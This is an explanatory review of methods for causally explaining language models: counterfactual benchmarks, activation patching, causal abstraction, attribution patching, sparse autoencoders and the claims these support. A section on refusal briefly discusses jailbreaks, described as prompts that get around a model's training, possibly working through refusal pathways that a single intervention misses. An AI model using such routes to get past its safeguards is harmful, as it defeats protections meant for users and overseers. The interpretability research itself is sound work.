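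Writing and checking more than 12,000 new reviews by hand is expensive, and each new subject needs its own set. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) used a large language model to write the alternative texts instead. It also tested matching, which, like the *CEBaB* baseline, looks for a suitable existing text. Matching was up to 1,000 times faster than generating a text, but the generated texts gave better explanations on *CEBaB*.

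### A benchmark that generates its own counterfactuals

That ranking reversed on a newer benchmark, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), which uses structural causal models for three kinds of text: interviews with nurses about workplace violence, forum posts about symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. Each causal model sets the values of at least eight concepts, and the language model GPT-4o turns them into a text of just over 300 words.

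To make a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, recalculate every concept it affects and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same template, invented author and noise. Changing an applicant's gender can therefore also change their education, whereas the *CEBaB* workers kept the other aspects fixed. The two benchmarks measure different effects, and an employer checking for discrimination might want to measure either one.

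Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five language models. An average error of 0 is perfect, and an average order score of 1 means that a method always ranks the effects of different changes correctly. Guessing would give an order score of about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a network fine-tuned for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concepts (the *CEBaB* baseline) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
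| Matching by general similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The counterfactuals written by a language model ranked effects no better than guessing. Toker and colleagues suggest that such texts did well on *CEBaB* because they resemble human edits, which were the standard there. In *LIBERTy*, the standard is what the causal model would have produced. This favors matching, because it selects from texts from the same generator. A real archive may have no close match for an unusual applicant.

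The fine-tuned network's lead also depends on which model it explains. Its error was 0.16 for DeBERTa, a small model trained on the benchmark's own data. For GPT-4o, the only large commercial model in the test and now an old one, the simple *CEBaB* baseline did nearly as well, with an error of 0.53 against the network's 0.48 and an order score of 0.67 against 0.70.

Toker and colleagues also report that GPT-4o responded weakly to demographic concepts, and they attribute this to training meant to reduce bias. But GPT-4o had no training on the benchmark's data, which could also explain the weak responses, and in the nurse interviews it responded more strongly to race than any of the other four models did.

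### Asking the model for a counterfactual

Researchers can also ask a language model what edit to its input would have changed its answer, then check by running the model on the edited input. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that the suggested edits usually changed the answer but were far larger than necessary. For example, a model might give 110 as the blood pressure at which it would have predicted low risk, when 135 would have been low enough. Smaller edits were less likely to change the answer.

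*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models produce edits that more reliably change their decisions. Prompts that guided the models with a rationale led to edits that were smaller and closer to human reasoning, but less faithful to what the models did.

### Do these explanations help anyone?

This result makes users' opinions a poor test of an explanation. Herrera (2025) also warns in *Making Sense of the Unsensible* that language models can give convincing explanations that do not reflect how they reached an answer. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) write in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that appropriate explanations "might foster trust", but users do not benefit from trusting a wrong explanation.

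None of the experiments on advice and concepts observed people using an explanation, so they don't settle the question. Chen and colleagues altered applicants' records on a computer, Karimi and colleagues simulated their applicants, and the text benchmarks compare explanations with model outputs. No study seems to have tested whether causal advice helps real applicants more than ordinary counterfactual advice. Researchers could test this by giving each kind of advice to randomly chosen applicants and recording who later gets a loan and who repays it.

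## How are causal experiments run inside a large language model?

Researchers run causal experiments inside a large language model by changing values while it runs and observing the effect on its output. These experiments are used to study how a model computes, for example, a job applicant's score, whereas rewriting the applicant's statement can only show that gender affects the score. Researchers can change any value in a model whose weights they have, and a gradient-based shortcut makes it practical to search for the important parts of models with billions of parameters. Working out what those parts compute is harder, because the most reliable methods can only test an explanation that researchers have already proposed.

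### A system with nothing hidden

In the hospital example, a missing severity column could reverse the drug's apparent effect. This usual problem of unobserved variables does not arise in a neural network, because a computer can save every number the network calculates. It can also replace any of those numbers and repeat the rest of the calculation exactly. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls networks "completely closed and controlled systems".

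The network's equations serve as a structural causal model, so researchers can apply the do-operation to them directly. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example with two true-or-false inputs. For one pair of input values, the two hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94 and the output is −1.2, which counts as false. Setting the first hidden value to 1.34 changes the output to 0.48, which counts as true.

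A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to each list, and a block of neurons processes each list separately and adds its result. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to score every possible next token. The numbers that these parts produce for a particular text are called the model's activations.

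Together, these calculations are a complete and correct causal account of the model. They are useless as an explanation, though, because there are billions of them and none is labeled with its meaning.

### Activation patching

Activation patching finds the parts of a model that matter for one behaviour. It uses two prompts that differ in a controlled way. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use a prompt that names the city Barcelona and asks for the country, and a second one that does the same for Beijing. The method then has five steps:

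1. Run the model on the Beijing prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Barcelona prompt and record the score it gives "Spain".
3. Run it on the Barcelona prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head at one position with the saved value from the Beijing run. Let the model calculate everything after that as usual.
4. Subtract the score in step 2 from the new one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other heads and positions.

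For a component n, the result is

effect of n = score(Barcelona prompt | do(n = its value on the Beijing prompt)) − score(Barcelona prompt)

A large drop means that the head carries information the model uses to answer "Spain" rather than "China". In *MIB*, a benchmark for these methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer replacing the head's output with a value from a real prompt to setting it to zero, because a head might never output zero in normal use and the model's response could be arbitrary. Patching still combines one head's Beijing value with other heads' Barcelona values, a combination that no single prompt might ever produce.

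The second prompt also determines what the experiment measures. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Mueller and colleagues point out that if the second prompt replaces one of these names with a random one, the experiment measures how the model chooses the recipient over a random name. That is a different task from producing the recipient's name.

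The direction of the patch also matters, because an experimenter who patches in only one direction can miss an important head. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce "Spain". Replacing one head's value in the Barcelona run with its Beijing value doesn't change the answer, because the other head still works. But inserting one head's Barcelona value into the Beijing run makes the model answer "Spain". If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed.

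### Testing what a part computes

Patching can show that a location in the network matters without showing what information it holds. Causal abstraction expresses a hypothesis about that information as a simple causal model whose variables correspond to locations in the network. If intervening on the simple model correctly predicts the result of the matching intervention on the network, the simple model is an abstraction of the network.

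Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at a certain location and then adds z. To test this, they run the network on (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, but replace the value at that location with the one it had for the input (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the inserted value represents 4 + 5, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention.

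An output of 12 would not settle the matter, because the network would also output 12 if the location held x + z or y + z. A different second input separates the three:

| What the location holds | Output after inserting its value from (4, 5, 6) | Output after inserting its value from (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
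| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. If each of the three numbers runs from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. A network that gives the predicted output for 940,000 of those pairs has an accuracy of 0.94.

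This is a stricter test than probing, in which researchers train a second model to read a variable from the activations. A probe might recover x + y from a location that the rest of the network does not use. Swapping the value at that location would leave the output at 6, showing that the output does not depend on it.

The variables in the hypothesis must also be specific enough that changing them has a definite effect. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of total cholesterol, which combines one kind that raises the rate of heart disease with another that lowers it. The effect of raising the total therefore depends on which kind rises.

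Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried the addition example on a real network. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without error, then tested the hypotheses at each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they could locate x, y and z separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the complete sum.

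No single hypothesis fit the layers in between. The hypothesis that the model had computed x + y was more accurate than those for the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 can use x when it processes y but can't yet use z. But it was only partly accurate, and the change from separate numbers to a total was gradual. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the same layer represents different quantities for different inputs. They therefore assign each input to the hypothesis that suits it and leave some inputs unexplained. Explaining more inputs lowers the accuracy.

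The hypothesis that the activations determine the total was perfectly accurate at every layer. This isn't informative, because swapping everything relevant to the answer also swaps the answer. High accuracy is impressive only if the hypothesis's predictions could easily have failed.

### Variables spread over many neurons

A network doesn't have to store x + y in one neuron. Suppose two neurons hold mixtures of two variables, a and b, as the two sensors did in an earlier example:

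neuron 1 = a + b

neuron 2 = a − b

Suppose one neuron holds a + b and another holds a − b. One input has a = 1 and b = 2, so the neurons are at 3 and −1. A second input has a = 5 and b = 3, so they are at 8 and 2. Moving only a from the second input to the first should put the neurons at 7 and 3. Copying just the first neuron gives 8 and −1, which corresponds to a = 3.5 and b = 4.5, so it changes both variables and gets neither right. Copying the sum of the two neurons from the second input, which is 10, and keeping their difference from the first, which is 4, gives the correct values of 7 and 3.

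Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically. It learns a rotation, which turns the original neurons into new coordinates, and swaps some of those coordinates:

new activations = h + Rᵀ(R × hₛ − R × h)

Here h is the list of activations for the first input, hₛ is the list for the second, and each row of R is a direction to swap. The search starts with a random R. For each of many input pairs, it makes the swap, runs the rest of the network and compares the output with the hypothesis's prediction. It then adjusts R to make the predicted output more likely, leaving the network unchanged. Researchers then measure accuracy on pairs they did not use in the search.

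Methods for recovering hidden variables from images need data from several environments to find the right axes. Inside a language model, the hypothesis guides the search for those axes instead, because it predicts the result of every swap.

### How Alpaca checks a price

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied an extended version of this search to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that follows written instructions. Their version also learns how many directions a variable needs. They asked Alpaca to say yes if an amount of money lay between two prices and no otherwise, which it did correctly 85% of the time. They then tested four explanations, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

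| What Alpaca might compute on the way to its answer | Best interchange accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the two prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The price range as a single variable | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

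For example, $5 is above the lower limit of a range from $2 to $8, and $1 is not. Copying the value thought to represent "above the lower limit" from the $1 prompt into the $5 prompt should change the answer from yes to no. Swaps like this worked about as often as Alpaca got the task right. (Accuracy can slightly exceed 85% because a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state.) The first two explanations are compatible because the first is part of the second.

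The result also held under new conditions. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on prompts with a range from $5.49 to $8.49, and it worked equally well for a range from $2.51 to $5.51. A rotation trained on yes-or-no answers still reached 0.83 when the model had to answer "True" or "False". These checks matter because a search over a table of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers can find patterns by chance. On an untrained network with random weights, the search reached an accuracy of up to 0.69, about the same as always predicting the most common answer. In the same kinds of check, that accuracy fell to zero.

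The experiment explains one step of an easy task. It doesn't explain how Alpaca determines which of two decimal numbers is larger. The researchers also limited the width of the price range because the model made too many mistakes outside that limit.

### The cost of trying everything

Alpaca has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads. Patching each head at each of 50 positions takes 51,200 runs for one pair of prompts, or about an hour and a half at ten runs a second. Patching individual neurons takes much longer. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching them all at the same speed would take more than eight years.

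Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. The gradient of the score measures how much the score changes when an activation changes very slightly, and multiplying it by the actual difference between the two prompts gives the estimated effect:

estimated effect of n = (value of n on the Beijing prompt − value on the Barcelona prompt) × gradient of the score with respect to n

This takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients for all components at once. These three passes replace 51,200 runs, or billions of runs.

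The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate, which is often false. An attention head computes the weight on an earlier token by passing a number s through an S-shaped curve. With only two tokens, the curve is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If s is 6 for one prompt and −2 for the other, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the curve is nearly flat at s = 6, so the gradient there predicts a change of only −0.02.

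Estimates can also be far off when a component's effects nearly cancel. If a component raises the score by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its total effect is 0.1. Overestimating the reduction through later layers by 10% lowers the estimated total to 0.01.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates only to shortlist components, then actually patching them. This rules out components that only seemed important, but it can't recover important ones that the estimates left out. To reduce these omissions, they calculate the attention curve exactly and repeat the estimate with one layer's contribution to the gradient blocked at a time. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on the size of any effect they have missed. Their tests used models with up to 12 billion parameters.

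### How accurate are the estimates?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with real patching in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the full range of effects. The estimated order of the components was also unreliable, with rank correlations between 0.35 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. In GPT-2, the head with the seventh-largest effect ranked 27th in the estimates because its estimated effect was 4.4 times too small. Even so, the estimates correctly identified 19 of the 20 most important heads for the task with Mary and John, so a generous shortlist would have worked well there.

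Zhang and Wang improve the estimate by including the curvature of the score, which is the rate at which the gradient itself changes. In the attention example, this moves the prediction only from −0.02 to −0.10. Dividing the change into five equal steps and recalculating the gradient and curvature at each one gives −0.92, close to the true −0.88. Their results show the same pattern in some cases but not in others:

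| Model and task | Error of the simple estimate | With curvature | With curvature, in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia (410 million), names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion), facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On the factual tasks, the correction barely helped. It also has to run separately for each component, which cancels much of the original saving. The one-step version took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours on a graphics processor for the models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

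Zhang and Wang therefore suggest correcting only the components that a reliability score marks as doubtful. But the score is the curvature term divided by the simple estimate, so calculating it already provides the one-step correction. Selecting components this way saves work only when the next step requires more computation, as the five-step version and real patching do.

### Sparse features and attribution graphs

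Heads and neurons are convenient to patch, but they may be the wrong units, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to find better ones without a hypothesis. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Its training minimises

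(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

so it uses as few features as it can. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly, give it a name such as "Texas", and then raise or lower it to see whether the model's output changes as the name suggests.

The list of features depends on choices made in training. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features found by a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. Researchers won't think to test a variable that is missing from the list. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in another position paper that a list of sparse features isn't guaranteed to be the only one that fits.

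*Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs, which connect such features with arrows in a diagram for a single prompt. The researchers replace the model's blocks of neurons with sparse features and fix the attention weights at their values for that prompt. Each arrow's strength is the effect of one feature on a later one, which they can then calculate by simple multiplication. After removing the weak arrows, they test the remaining ones by changing features in the original model.

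Lindsey and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to the answer, Austin. Replacing the Texas features with ones for California made the model answer Sacramento. This is an interchange intervention like the one on x + y, except that the researchers got the idea for the intermediate variable from the graph.

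The researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Because the method fixes the attention weights, the graphs also can't show why a head attended to one word rather than another, which may be the most important step in some tasks.

### What the benchmarks found

Mueller and colleagues built *MIB* to compare methods on the same models and tasks, with one track for circuits and another for variables. A circuit is a set of components and connections that is supposed to carry out a task. To test one, they replace everything outside it with values from a second prompt and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains:

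faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is how much higher the model scores the correct answer than the answer that fits the second prompt. Suppose m is 3 for the full model and −3 for the model with everything replaced. A circuit with an m of 2.4 then has a faithfulness of (2.4 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 5.4/6, or 0.9. *MIB* measures faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and averages its distance from 1, so a score of 0 is perfect.

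Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results from a competition on this benchmark. These are the scores for Llama 3.1, the largest of its models:

| Task | Random circuit | Gradient estimate | Gradient averaged over several points between the two prompts' activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names (Mary and John) | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
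| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Easy school science | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Difficult school science | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

The methods performed almost perfectly on names and arithmetic, which researchers had already studied extensively, but worse on the tasks that Mueller and colleagues chose because they were less familiar. Averaging the gradient worsened the results on science questions, even though it should make the gradient more accurate.

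The three competing teams made further gains, for example by combining several methods' estimates or by removing connections whose effect changed from positive to negative when they resampled the data. These gains did not always carry over to other models. One method scored 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen 2.5, not far from the 0.72 of a random circuit.

*MIB* also includes a network trained to use a known circuit. The best method tested ranked a connection from that circuit above one outside it 81% of the time, compared with 44% for random scores. So a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour very closely even when the method that found it is only moderately good at identifying the true connections.

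In the track for variables, distributed alignment search did best, and sparse features did no better than ordinary neurons. This comparison favours the search, which trains on the predictions of the correct hypothesis, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features without information about the task. The test is fair for researchers who already know which variable to look for, but it doesn't measure how well sparse features help find variables nobody had considered. The only team to enter this track in the competition improved on the earlier results by using projections that can capture curved patterns in the activations, which a rotation cannot.

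The models in *MIB* have at most 8 billion parameters, but companies have run similar experiments on larger commercial models. Anthropic's researchers extracted sparse features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and in 2026 they altered representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see how its behaviour changed. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of these models or release their weights, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments.

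### What people still have to supply

Software can now run the patches, estimate the effects, learn the rotation and extract the features. People still choose the behaviour to explain, the pair of prompts and the score, and each choice can change which components seem important. With attribution graphs, people also name the features and decide which to group as "Texas".

Causal abstraction depends most of all on people's ideas about how the network works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the method as a "what-then-where" strategy, in which researchers propose an algorithm and then search the network for it. If the search fails, the algorithm may be wrong, or the network may store its variables in a form that a rotation can't separate. Even a successful search doesn't rule out a better explanation that nobody proposed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could test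 only the causal models they thought of. Pîslar and colleagues could list the possible intermediate sums for adding three numbers, but no one has a comparable list of the steps a model might use to write a computer program or refuse a request.

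## What do experiments inside a model prove about how it works?

A patching experiment can prove that a particular change inside a model altered its output on the prompts tested. Researchers often want to claim more, such as that they have found the mechanism behind a behaviour. To do so, they have to rule out other explanations that fit the same results. There can be thousands of these in networks small enough for researchers to list them. A method that searches for an explanation may even find one in a network that has learned nothing.

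### Three claims about refusal

Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, when a language model declines a harmful request. Even if researchers can accurately predict refusal from one layer's activations, they have found only a correlation. The activations might represent the topic of weapons, which is common in refused prompts, while something else determines whether the model refuses.

Suppose the researchers then set those activations to a chosen value, and the refusal rate on their test prompts rises from 20% to 90%. They have shown that the change increases refusals, but only on average across those prompts. Other parts of the model may be able to produce refusals too. A new jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around the model's training, might work through one of those parts, and the same change might not stop it.

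A third kind of claim, the counterfactual, concerns what would have happened in a single case, such as whether a certain change would have made the model refuse a prompt that had jailbroken it. Researchers can check such a claim about a model, though not about a patient, by running the same prompt again with the change. The result applies only to that prompt. It is harder to test whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, because researchers need to know which activations represent this recognition and what to hold fixed when they change them. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data.

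### Patches that open a dormant pathway

A patch can produce the expected output through a route that the model never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that simply outputs its input, x. It has three hidden values:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal passes through h₃. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. The table shows what happens when an experimenter runs the network on x = 1 and patches in values from a run on x = 5:

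| Copied from the run on 5 | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The sum h₁ + h₂, keeping their difference | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch works as well as copying h₃. The sum differs between the two runs only because h₁ differs, but the patch spreads that difference over both h₁ and h₂, which activates h₂. Distributed alignment search looks for directions that produce the right output when swapped, and that criterion doesn't favor h₃ over this sum.

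Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using the task in which the model has to name Mary rather than John. They searched for a direction that represents which name came first. One search covered a block of 3,072 neurons that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. The block passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its directions cannot affect anything later. The other search covered the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. The figures show how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, so 100% removes the preference and anything higher reverses it:

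| What the patch replaced | Block of neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the block of neurons, most of the effect depended on activations that the rest of the model cannot use, and replacing the whole block slightly strengthened the correct answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. (No direction there is completely disconnected, so the researchers removed the part that three important attention heads do not use.)

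Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the inventors of alignment search, disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and describe such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They also point out that the patch in the block of neurons changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, and they read this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that an effect of this size still matters, because three such components together would change the answer.

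Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed the facts a model recalled, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it could easily overfit. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which was tested on new names and sentence templates.

Their most technical argument is that the check for disconnected parts would reject even h₃ in the small network. They calculate that removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves only 20% of its effect, but they leave the shortened direction at its reduced length. Once rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, h₃ keeps its full effect, and so does h₁ + h₂. The check therefore can't distinguish the two in this network, because the output depends on only one combination of hidden values. GPT-2's block outputs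 768 numbers, so the check is more informative there.

Both groups found a direction in the residual stream that changed the model's answer at least 70% of the time. A researcher studying refusal could run the same checks by patching both the whole component and the chosen direction, and by removing whatever later layers cannot use.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even when a patch uses the normal pathway, its result may fit several explanations. For example, "exclusive or" is true when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is true. A network could compute it either as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two algorithms always give the same output but use different intermediate steps.

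*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports a test of every circuit in a network that has two hidden layers of three neurons each and was trained on this function. The researchers tested each circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed the function perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

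Starting from the algorithm did not solve the problem. For each of two candidate algorithms, the researchers looked for places in the network where swapping values always gave the output the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The number of circuit interpretations grew quickly with the size of the network, from a median of 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to about 910,000 with five. The larger figure is an undercount because the search skipped the denser circuits. None of the trained networks had exactly one interpretation. Choosing the simplest still left more than one candidate, and it is hard to justify rejecting a completely different algorithm just because it needs one more neuron.

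These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The paper counts two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and many of the circuits must overlap heavily. The networks were also tiny. In a larger one, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. A language model must do far more with its neurons, so it may have fewer alternative explanations, but nobody can list them all to check.

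Two teams could therefore find different circuits that both reproduce a model's refusals on the same test prompts. If the circuits predict different responses to a new jailbreak, the teams can test which prediction is right. If the circuits always predict the same output, the choice between them may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control refusals.

### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

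Alignment search usually allows only a rotation between the network's activations and the variables of the proposed algorithm. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without it, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the same task, under five assumptions:

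- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

The second and third assumptions explain why a match is always possible. If every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough map can recover the input from them, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and set the activations to produce that output. The map then performs the computation attributed to the network. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, because the map needs perfect information about the network. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

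Their experiments suggest that people often can. They tested Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from different stages of training, on the task with two names. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a neural network as the map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This accuracy was measured on examples that the map had not trained on, so the map had not simply memorised the answers.

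The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, even before training began. A rotation came close to that accuracy only when the model was fully trained. Simpler maps became sufficient as training continued, so the complexity a map needs is some evidence of what the model has learned.

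More flexible maps can also hide useful differences between layers. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of inputs, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. This difference disappeared with the neural maps. One proposed algorithm, which required a copy of the first input, stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps.

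Allowing only rotations avoids the trivial matches but assumes that models store variables along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some information is stored in other ways, and they know of no principled rule for how complex a map should be. Comparison with an untrained network can at least expose a map that would fit any network. Rotations passed a version of this test in the Alpaca study described earlier, because their accuracy on random weights fell to zero under new conditions.

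### Features that change with the size of the autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. About a third of the features in Leask and colleagues' larger autoencoder were missing from their smaller one. Lin and Liu report that Leask and colleagues could also break down features from larger autoencoders into combinations of features from smaller ones.

A small autoencoder might have one feature for refusal, while a larger one has separate features for refusing medical advice and refusing help with weapons. Changing any of these features could alter the model's behaviour, so a successful intervention doesn't show which autoencoder's features are the units the model itself uses.

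The training objective doesn't settle the question either, because several lists can satisfy it about equally well. Human-readable labels are also weak evidence. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which automatically written descriptions of features scored well even for models with random weights.

### Do researchers state their assumptions?

Most of these problems concern identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experimental result supports one causal explanation over others. The conclusion of a patching study, for example, may depend on the patch not having opened a dormant pathway. In a 2026 audit, Lin and Liu report that none of 30 research papers had a section setting out such assumptions.

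Two people produced that figure by coding the papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details, which are unlikely to show whether the main text contained such a section. The sample was also purposive rather than random, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common the practice is across the field.

A smaller audit of ten papers did include a search of the main texts. None had a section dedicated to its assumptions, but six discussed them in part. Only one person coded these papers. In the larger audit, the two coders often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

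In a pilot study of how researchers word their conclusions, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the experiments behind them and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Typical examples were calling a set of components "the circuit" or saying that a layer "encodes" a concept. Joshi and colleagues had to judge how strong a claim each verb makes, and some papers may use "encodes" only to mean that a concept can be predicted from the activations.

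### Making a claim that others can test

Joshi and colleagues want each study to state its estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to measure. For refusal, this could be

effect = P(refuse | do(activations = a)) − P(refuse)

where a is a chosen set of values and both probabilities are averages over a specified collection of prompts. This is easier to check than a claim to have found "the refusal mechanism", and it makes clear that another collection of prompts could give another answer.

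Lin and Liu propose that papers also say whether their claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They accept that these statements could become boilerplate, and suggest reviewers look for assumptions that a specific result could contradict.

Testing a result on new prompts is the most direct way to find out whether it generalises. If researchers split one collection of jailbreaks at random, the test prompts will resemble the ones used to find the effect. Holding out a whole type of jailbreak, such as requests written in code, is a harder test.

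Another remedy is to use methods whose answer is provably unique. Sparse shift autoencoders, which Joshi and other colleagues introduced in 2025, learn from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. They represent the difference between the two texts' activations as a small set of changes. If the pairs vary enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that change, up to their order and scale.

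The guarantee depends on the data. If every pair that differs in harmfulness also differs in politeness, and always in the same proportion, the method cannot separate the two concepts. Researchers would need some pairs in which a polite request is harmful and others in which a rude one is harmless. They can use the proof to decide what data to collect, but they still have to check that the data meet its condition.

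Not every use requires this much precision. According to Joshi and colleagues, a classifier can work even if the concepts are mixed together, as long as a straight boundary separates the classes. Steering a model may require only the group of directions that belongs to a concept, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating it from everything else.

### Is a useful result enough?

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs unique explanations. In 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues argued for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose a measurable task where success would help with a real goal, then judge methods by how well they do on it. If a change to a model's activations reliably makes it refuse dangerous requests, a developer can use that change without knowing whether the model has other refusal mechanisms.

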